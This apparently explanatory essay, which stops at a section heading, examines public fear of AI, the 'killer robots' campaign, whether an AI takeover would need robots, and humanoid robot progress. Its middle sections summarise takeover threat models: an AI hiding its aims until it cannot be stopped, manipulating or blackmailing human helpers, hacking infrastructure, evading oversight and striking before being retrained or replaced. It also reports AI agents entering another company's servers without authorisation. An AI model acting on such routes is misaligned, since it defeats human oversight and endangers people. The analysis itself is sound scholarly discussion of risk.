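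Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. For many, the first image of a bad future was the Terminator. About a third just named a film and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant; one student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it. Another said he had never seen *The Terminator* but was influenced by it anyway. The story had reached people like him through jokes, internet memes and conversation.

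The students found good futures harder to describe. They spoke briefly of better healthcare, or of robots that would wash the dishes, and could think of few films to draw on. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap". It fits one student's observation that a film in which everybody is happy has no plot.

Asking people to describe a nightmare encourages them to think of films, and sixty students in one city don't represent the general public. But the students rarely mistook such images for forecasts. Most thought that films held some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Using a fluent chatbot made the films seem less far-fetched to some of them, while others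 concluded that the films had exaggerated.

### Whether films and headlines raise the fear

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a British sample about eight common stories about AI, and six caused more concern than excitement. Four of the stories were hopeful, and each had a matching fear: a much longer life and losing one's humanity, freedom from work and becoming useless, machines that satisfy every desire and people preferring machines to each other, and power over one's enemies and machines rising against their makers. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. A longer life and freedom from work excited people more than they worried them, but the other two hopes did the opposite. The survey can't show where the worry came from, because someone who had never seen a film might also dislike the idea of a robot uprising.

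In the American survey that Liang and Lee analysed, viewing habits explained almost none of the variation in fear. If films made people afraid, those who watched the most would probably have been the most afraid. *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, a 2016 paper by S. Shyam Sundar, T. Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung, reports a survey of 379 older adults, with an average age of 66, who were asked which robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who recalled more of them were less anxious about robots, and those who recalled human-looking or sympathetic ones had more favourable attitudes.

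That result casts doubt on the idea that film robots generally frighten people, since the robots in films include R2-D2 as well as the Terminator. It doesn't prove that films calm people down, because people who already like robots may remember more of the ones they have seen. One experiment showed people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role. They came away with a clearer idea of what humanoids are than people who had watched a different film, and people with a clearer idea tended to feel closer to humanoids. A film about a murderous robot might well have had a different effect.

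Experiments with news are larger and easier to interpret. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the style consistent across topics.

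Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 points in the third. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31 points, which is proportionally about half as large, and it could have been chance after a correction for the many comparisons. Frightening headlines therefore seem to change beliefs slightly. Whichever headlines people read, they rated present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely than existential ones.

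These experiments measured belief rather than fear, and the capability question did not separate whether AI could cause a harm from how likely it was to do so. The experiments also did not test films or pictures. An effect from five headlines may fade within days, or it may build up in someone who reads such headlines every week, and researchers can't determine which from a single survey.

A live argument gives people reasons, which a picture of a metal skull doesn't, and it may move them further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard book talk about existential risk from AI, followed by a conversation that presented both sides. The audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more. But attendance wasn't randomly assigned, and an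 audience that starts at 50% is unusual. There was also no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from being asked the same question twice at an event about the danger.

Other recent experiments have tested which features of a machine people find threatening. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varied whether AI was described as sentient, meaning able to feel, or as autonomous. Describing AI as sentient did more to make people think it had a mind, but had inconsistent effects on how harmful it seemed. The paper suggests that people who hear that a machine can feel may also assume that it acts on its own, and that this assumption may be what makes it seem threatening. Stories that combine feeling with autonomy or human-like intelligence may therefore alarm people more than stories about a machine's senses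 or emotions. If so, a machine without a body, such as HAL, might be as frightening as the Terminator.

### "Killer robots" as a campaign

Campaigners against autonomous weapons deliberately adopted the language of science fiction. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in London in 2013, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. At its launch, it brought a friendly-looking robot to Westminster. Opponents accused it of using popular culture to scare people.

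The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in an experiment they published in 2018 and described for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave an opinion on weapons. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

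Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the keenest fans. When respondents explained their views in their own words, they gave moral and practical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction.

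Young and Carpenter randomised the order of their questions and did not show anyone a film, so their experiment can show what happens when people remember films they have already seen. The fans may have differed from everyone else before they saw those films. An effect found only in one small group is also more likely to be due to chance than one found across the sample. Opposing autonomous weapons is different from fearing a takeover, since a person can object to them precisely because soldiers would use them as ordered.

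The result agrees with earlier work by Carpenter, who found that support for a ban stayed the same whether the question named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or just "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons", although the phrase seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a reply, agreed with much of this but stressed that support for the weapons depends on context and rises when a survey presents them as necessary. Military arguments therefore seem to change public opinion about autonomous weapons more than the phrase "killer robots" does.

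The campaign's most famous picture came from *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film that the Future of Life Institute made for the purpose. Tegmark helped to found the institute, and Russell speaks at the end of the film. The campaign showed it at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva. In the opening scene, a salesman on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones then murder politicians and students, and nobody can tell who sent them.

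The fragility argument hardly applies to the machines in *Slaughterbots*. Unlike the robots in *The Terminator*, they are small drones that have no legs to trip over, are cheap enough to lose and need to work only once. They also never rebel. Unknown people pick the victims, so the film is a warning about misuse. Paul Scharre, who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected that it left out the defences that armies and police would develop against small drones. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues answered that such defences were far from adequate. The film had led to a debate about a weapon that engineers could assess, which few pictures of the Terminator have done. Millions of people watched it online, but view counts don't show how many changed their minds.

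### Whether people dismiss the risk as fiction

Hawking and Russell worried that people would treat a real danger as entertainment. Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with students give this worry some support. Many of the students placed the events of science fiction films 100 to 200 years away, which let them take the stories half seriously without worrying now. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a "boomerang effect". They also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because these resemble film plots. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the interviews and did not test whether people take a warning less seriously when it resembles a film.

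Experts also often say that dramatic stories draw attention away from the harms AI is already doing. Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence and human extinction might distract the public from more pressing issues. Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea in their three experiments and found no consistent evidence for it. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger, later experiment did not repeat the result.

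People may also set the risk aside for reasons unrelated to films. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The authors work for campaigning and policy organisations and wanted to know what moves people to act. This is a different question from what people believe, because someone may fully accept that AI could end humanity and still do nothing about it.

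Of the three claims, only the one about the picture has strong support. Frightening headlines can slightly raise belief in the danger, but the evidence that films do the same is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite. The idea that such pictures lead readers to dismiss the warning has been suggested more often than measured. A direct test of the complaint from 2014 would be cheap. Researchers could randomly assign readers to see the same warning with a Terminator, a photograph of a data centre, or no picture, and then ask how likely the danger is, how afraid they feel and whether the warning deserves to be taken seriously. These questions would need separate answers because the Terminator could make some readers more afraid and others less likely to believe the warning.

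## Whether a takeover would need robots

Max Tegmark thought pictures of armed robots showed the wrong danger, because an AI could take over without robots. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that a superhuman AI whose goals conflict with human ones "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". With that connection, it might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. Even if robots were physically impossible, the page adds, a very clever and very rich AI could get people to do its physical work by paying or tricking them.

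The first premise of the fragility argument is that a takeover needs force, and the second is that robots would have to supply it. According to this reply, the second premise is false and the first is doubtful.

### A connection instead of a body

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, gave an early version of the argument in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that thinks much faster than people but has only internet access. To start acting on the physical world, it would need help from just one person, whom it could pay, blackmail or fool. He didn't expect it to rely on people for long, because human hands would be far too slow. It would seek tools that could act about as fast as it could think. His main example was molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built from individual molecules.

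Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six skills that could help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. None of them requires a body. In his scenario the AI hides its aims while it prepares, and it acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a fictional AI that works through money and human helpers. It causes a disaster that kills many people but leaves the rest alive because it still needs workers. It gets rid of them only once machines can replace them.

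All three accounts begin without robots but end with the AI controlling advanced machines of some kind, so engineers can still question whether those machines are possible and how long they would take to develop. Living cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but even a very intelligent designer might not be able to invent a new kind within weeks, because research usually involves experiments that take time however fast the researcher thinks. Yudkowsky's scenario depends heavily on such rapid invention, whereas an AI that kept using people could manage without new technology.

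The Future of Life Institute supports its argument by comparing AI to humans, who it says control tigers because they are smarter, not stronger. Like Kevin Warwick's forecast, this comparison leaves out how much people's hands helped them. It works only if an AI could get people or machines to act for it.

### What each route needs from the physical world

An AI could get people to act for it. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the most destructive people in history used words to get others to fight for them, and were not the strongest themselves. To do the same, an AI would need money or a convincing story, and helpers who were in the right places and willing to act.

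An AI that relied on human helpers instead of robots would also need them to keep quiet. If each helper has a 1% chance of reporting something suspicious, independently of the others, the chance that none of 100 helpers does so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 500 helpers it is under 1%. A large conspiracy is therefore hard to hide if its members understand what they are doing. Someone hired online for an ordinary delivery job may notice nothing to report, which is why the Future of Life Institute imagines people helping unwittingly.

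An AI could also break into computers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and entered the servers of another company, Hugging Face, without authorisation. The intrusion showed that AI agents can do harm without a body, but not that they could take over. People discovered it and moved to contain it, and getting into a company's servers is very different from keeping control of a society that is trying to take it back.

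According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting being shut down before a takeover was possible. The article also cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, although that report came out before the summer's intrusions.

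A program that has broken into a computer still needs the computer to have power, cooling and a connection. It can cause physical damage only through equipment that computers already operate, such as pumps and electrical switches. Such equipment is common, and RAND, an American research organisation that works on security, built a crisis exercise around it called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which participants played members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks, with no known motive. The agents controlled water and power systems as well as robots and drones.

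Many participants thought the government's existing capabilities would not be enough and an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted backup communications, a plan drawn up in advance, and a fast way to identify the attacker, because they would respond very differently to China, terrorists or an AI. But the agents' spread was part of the scenario they were given, so the exercise tested how officials might respond to such an attack and is not evidence that one could happen.

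The third route is to misuse existing nuclear weapons or biological laboratories. The AI would not have to build them, but people guard, maintain and operate them. RAND's 2025 report on extinction concluded that an AI acting through biology would need either human assistance or generally capable robots, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). For nuclear weapons, the report considered governments giving AI a role in launch decisions, AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and AI gaining unauthorised control. The first two involve a human decision, and in the third an advanced AI would most likely act through computer systems, so none of them needs a robot.

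Capable robots would still make a takeover easier. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, including driverless cars and drones as well as humanoids, might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile state or a rogue AI. They also expect that if robots take over much of the repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore services after an attack. Among other measures, they recommend building robots for particular jobs, because a machine that can do only one thing is less useful to a hijacker.

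### Why AI systems need people

The best successor to the fragility argument concerns maintenance. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts published a reply arguing that the AI would probably not survive either, because computers need electricity, people run the power stations, and the grid has countless parts that can break and need replacing. By the essay's estimate, the graphics chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes a handful of specialised companies around the world working together, and much of what their engineers know is not written down.

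ARI, an American policy group, divides the production of AI into models, data centres and hardware manufacturing. Only models are mainly software, and an AI that stole a copy of itself would still need computers to run it on.

Electricity would be the first problem, since a grid without operators would probably fail within days or weeks. The chips would last longer. If their ages were evenly spread and each lasted six years, half of them would still work after three years. A system with its own solar panels and a warehouse of spares could keep a small part of itself going for much longer. One reader fairly objected that the AI Impacts essay overlooked partial solutions of this kind. But a stockpile would eventually run out, so an AI with plans for the distant future would have to make new chips.

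The essay considers several other ways the AI might overcome its dependence on human workers. The AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it could not be sure of this without trying, and a mistake would be fatal. It might practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own power grid and chip factories much more easily than they would notice it hiding its motives. It might force or persuade the necessary workers to help, but they are spread across many countries, and it would need nearly all of them to cooperate.

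An AI might also not care whether it survives. The essay answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, but concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. The self-sufficiency argument therefore offers no reassurance about a system that destroys people by mistake or doesn't look ahead, and little about a person who uses AI to kill and doesn't expect to survive.

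### How long the dependence might last

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for AI. In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) argued that it was unproductive to debate whether AI had already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual task a person can. She suggested asking instead when a population of AI systems could survive and grow without humans, and thought this plausible within five to ten years.

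In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee considered whether machines could keep the power on, repair themselves, mine raw materials and make more chips if a plague killed everyone. Cotra thought it more likely than not that they could within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

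Cotra and Lee disagreed mainly about why humanoid robots, which companies already make by the thousand, are not very useful yet. Cotra thought the main reason was their software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thought the bodies were also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts.

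Lee based his caution on sidewalk delivery robots from a company called Starship, which are wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well when he saw them, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, and he suspected that repairs, human labour and low profits had held them back. Driverless taxis had also spread slowly, even after the technology worked. Lee expected it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots.

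Simple arithmetic shows that the two forecasts are closer than they look. Suppose factories make 10,000 usable humanoids this year and double their output every year, and that none of the robots wears out. After *n* years they will have made

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

robots. That is about 10 million after ten years. The total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra thought that millions of bodies could support an AI civilisation of reasonable size, which fits her ten-year forecast if the doubling has already begun. Lee's figure of 10 to 20 years also fits the formula, but he would start counting only when somebody builds a robot that is good enough.

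Robots wear out, and repairs have to leave them time for other work. Suppose a robot works for *T* days between breakdowns, and each repair, including making the spare parts, takes *R* days of robot labour. Repairs then take up a share *R*/*T* of all the robots' work. If each robot breaks down once a week and a repair takes one day, the share is one seventh, which is manageable. If a repair takes seven days, the robots have no time for anything else, however many of them there are. People do most of the repairs today, which hides this problem.

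Lee's other worry was unwritten knowledge. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will want to train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn by reading textbooks and experimenting. She also thought that AI might skip humanoid robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepted that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but said it could take decades. The same disagreement arises over Yudkowsky's molecular machines.

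### RAND's extinction scenarios

RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could succeed. The analysis was done by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove its own hypothesis, which was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

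| Scenario | Why extinction would be difficult | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | More than 12,000 warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Isolated communities would survive unless something else reached them | Unclear how likely, but not possible to rule out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Someone would have to make a huge quantity of powerful greenhouse gases in secret | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

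The team set such a high bar because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since survivors could move towards the poles. But the last scenario might disprove the team's hypothesis, because greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide exist and can last in the atmosphere for centuries. Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but not impossible.

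The team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the physical systems that would do the damage
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

If the AI lacked any one of these, the attempt would fail. The last requirement is the one in the self-sufficiency argument. The Sociable reports that the team expected the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, leaving the AI unable to pursue the survivors. Robots appear in the list only indirectly, as one way of controlling physical systems or replacing maintenance workers.

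Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposed halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. But he supported AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics.

### Control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, answered in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. It pointed out that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way would have no reason to hurry in deciding what to do with the survivors.

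The example shows that taking control can require far less killing than extinction. But the bombers were supporting an army that had already invaded the Netherlands, and Germany then needed soldiers, police and Dutch officials to run the country for five years. The case therefore supports the view that conquest needs physical force, but doesn't show who would provide that force for an AI. The Observatory suggests that the AI could influence people through the media, or hire them with money stolen from banks. One reader objected that the reply gave no concrete plan and had changed the subject from extinction to loss of control. The point about changing the subject is a fair defence of RAND's report, which was meant to cover only extinction. But the report's finding that extinction would be very hard to cause is not much reassurance about takeover.

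If an AI needed people's work, they would have some power over it because they could strike. Lee could imagine a society in which an AI made all the high-level decisions and people wore cameras and took instructions through earpieces. He thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he hoped nobody would put up with it. A strike would be difficult, though. The same power stations supply data centres, homes and hospitals, so workers who shut them down would also harm their own families. They would have to coordinate while the AI controlled many of their means of communication. Many human governments have stayed in power for years with most of the population against them, because no one wanted to resist alone.

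How much power people have also depends on how many of them the AI needs. Cotra guessed that tens of millions are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. Cotra thought automation might reduce the number to thousands, but Lee disagreed because many jobs need a person on site for the 1% of the work that a machine can't do, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. Cotra pointed out that an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might coerce them or find volunteers. But even tens of millions of people are less than 1% of humanity, so an AI could depend on a large workforce and still have little need for most people.

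An AI might also wait until robots could replace its workers. AI Impacts argued that people would notice an AI testing its ability to live without them. The argument is weaker if companies do the testing themselves, because nobody would be suspicious of robots running a chip factory if the owner had bought them to save on wages. But waiting is risky for the AI. Its developers might discover its goals, retrain it or replace it with a newer system, and people would have more time to prepare. An AI that expected to be replaced within a year might act before it was ready, or never get a chance to act.

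### Whether intelligence would turn into power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject many of the assumptions behind these scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because organisations had to learn how to use them. They distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that people can limit that power even if capabilities grow. Companies can restrict a system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. They also doubt that anyone would give a system control over something important before it had proved reliable in less important jobs. They think people would usually notice that a machine had badly misunderstood its instructions long before it could cause a catastrophe.

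Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, makes a similar point in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. He says nobody can simply insert a superintelligent computer into armies and governments that have developed over decades. Unlike the fragility argument, this argument would still apply to an AI with excellent robots, as long as people kept the robots under control.

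One weakness of the argument is that it concerns only power that people choose to give, while the agents that entered Hugging Face's servers used access that nobody had authorised. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this calls for better security, which is an ordinary engineering problem. Institutions may also be less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. RAND has warned in a separate paper that governments are rapidly bringing AI into their work, including national defence, and that misbehaving AI will become one of the normal risks they face. An organisation that adopts a system because its competitors have may not wait for evidence that the system is reliable.

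Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* takes a middle position between these views. It advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms for now, but says they will need protective measures as AI approaches human-level intelligence. To follow that advice, they would have to know when the danger was getting closer. Cotra has suggested that researchers could measure this by mapping everything that keeps AI running, from mines to power stations, counting the people it still depends on, and tracking how that number changes.

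## Robots in the 2020s: humanoid races, accidents and armed drones

The third premise of the fragility argument is that robots are too weak and unreliable to supply the force a takeover would need. Engineers can test this, and the 2015 DARPA finals supported it. The evidence since then is mixed. A humanoid robot can now outrun any person over 21 kilometres. But in October 2026 a new model lost part of a leg in a failed side flip, shortly after its maker had shown it kicking in a car door.

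### Two half marathons in Beijing

On 19 April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started what the organisers called the world's first half marathon for humanoids. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) describes one that fell at the starting line, one whose head came off and rolled along the ground, and one that collapsed and broke into pieces. Four finished within the four-hour limit. Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025) counts six finishers, presumably including two that missed the limit. It lists overheating, poor stability and battery life as the main problems, and says most teams swapped in another robot during the race.

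Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the half-marathon in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, a slow jog averaging 7.9 kilometres an hour. Its team changed the battery three times, according to Zhao (2025), in *Chinese humanoid robot completes half-marathon in 2 hours 40 minutes*. If the four batteries lasted equally long, each gave about 40 minutes of running.

Exactly a year later, more than 100 robots entered the second race. The winner, a robot called Lightning from the smartphone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of 25.1 kilometres an hour. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set a month earlier, was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Lightning found its own way round the course. Another Honor robot, steered remotely by a person, finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the scoring rules favoured autonomy. The Associated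 Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots navigated by themselves.

Robots still fell in the second race. One fell flat at the start, and another ran into a barrier. The winner, Lightning, was faster than any human runner, but it crashed into a barricade on the last stretch, fell, and needed people to help it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

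Times over shorter distances fell just as sharply between the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025, and the second, in August 2026. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives both years' results for large robots.

| Distance | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
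| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

### What changed

One likely cause of the improvement is learned control. In 2015, teams mostly programmed their robots to plan each footstep from equations. Many companies now train a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a score for each attempt, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Engineers might give it points for moving forward at the right speed and deduct points for falling or wasting energy. The robot does most of this learning in a computer simulation, where falls do no damage. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the chip company Nvidia simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once and taught it to walk on flat ground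 in under four minutes.

A simulation never matches a real robot exactly, so engineers vary the friction of the floor, the weight of the body and the strength of the motors from one simulated copy to the next, and give the robots random shoves. A network that works in all of these versions has a good chance of working on the real machine.

On the robot, the network typically chooses a target angle for each joint about 50 times a second. A simpler controller then sets the motor's turning force, or torque:

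τ = k₁(q* − q) − k₂q̇

Here *q* is the joint's present angle, *q*\* the target angle set by the network, and *q̇* the speed at which the joint is turning. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it so it doesn't overshoot. An uncorrected lean still grows about as fast as it did in 2015. But training exposes a network to millions of simulated stumbles, including many that no engineer would have thought to program.

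Motor cooling also matters in a long race. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times as much heat. Robots can withstand this for a few seconds, but the heat builds up over a half marathon. Honor gave Lightning a liquid-cooling system and 95 cm legs modeled on those of elite runners.

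Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each change contributed. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thought the race showed the quality of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any scientific advance. Scott Walter, another robotics specialist, similarly attributed the August records mostly to mechanical tuning for a single task in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026).

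### What a racecourse does not test

A racecourse has few of the difficulties a robot would meet elsewhere. The organisers choose the route and keep traffic off it. The 2025 course had 14 turns and slopes of up to 9 degrees, according to CGTN (2025), and a divider separated the robots from the human runners. Newsday's *No sweat* (2025) describes engineers accompanying their machines. A robot in a race doesn't have to open a door, pick anything up, or deal with someone who is trying to stop it.

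Only one team completed the 4 × 100 metre relay at the August games. It took 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds, more than six times the 38.15 seconds that a single Tiangong Ultra had taken to run 400 metres. A team member blamed the baton exchange, saying that large robots running on preset paths could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide.

Robots also had trouble stopping. At an average of 11.6 metres per second, even a body with good grip (a friction coefficient of 0.7) needs nearly 10 metres to stop, and a two-legged robot must brake without pitching forward. *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (Global Times, 2026) reports that one robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance after the finish and crashed hard. During practice, another hit a padded wall, staggered backwards, fell and burst into sparks at the hip. Landymore couldn't independently confirm the video for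 *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (2026), but several people had filmed the crash from different angles.

The races disprove the general claim that robots can't stay on their feet, but they provide much less evidence about whether a robot could fight its way through a building or run a power station afterwards.

### Hands

The most detailed case against humanoids in recent years came from Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1970s and whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot military robot. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots to customers who might otherwise wait for humanoids.

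Brooks's argument starts with the hand. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. A human hand also has about 17,000 touch receptors sensitive to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

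Companies such as Tesla and Figure have said they will train humanoids largely on video of people working. They hope to repeat the success of language models, which learned from huge amounts of text with little help from hand-written rules. Brooks thinks the comparison is misleading because speech recognition, image recognition and language models all depended on a long tradition of recording the right signals. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound carry speech, cameras preserve what an eye needs, and writing preserves language. No such tradition exists for touch, which nobody can yet record, store and replay properly. A video of a hand shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed.

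Several readers objected in the comments. One mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that she couldn't, for example, find something in a pocket by feel. Another reader argued that machines could learn the same tasks through other sensors, such as ultrasound or infrared. Brooks accepted this, since he was criticizing training from ordinary cameras alone.

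A third reader raised a more serious difficulty, which is that touch could turn out to be another input that learning can do without. Language models mastered language from text, although sceptics had argued that no program could, because words refer to things it has never seen or felt. Brooks himself writes that the models did better than anyone had expected. But the same reader pointed out that nobody has a store of data on dexterity as large as the internet's store of text, and that collecting one would be enormously expensive.

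Footage of falling robots doesn't show why dexterity should take a long time to develop, but Brooks gives a reason. A machine needs sensitive fingers to replace a bearing or rewire a pump, but not to run into someone or carry a bomb. His case is therefore better support for the argument that AI systems still depend on human labour than for the premise that robots are too weak to hurt anyone. It is also limited in time, since he expects plenty of robots called humanoids in 15 years, many of them with wheels for feet and grippers or suction cups for hands.

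### Where the robots work

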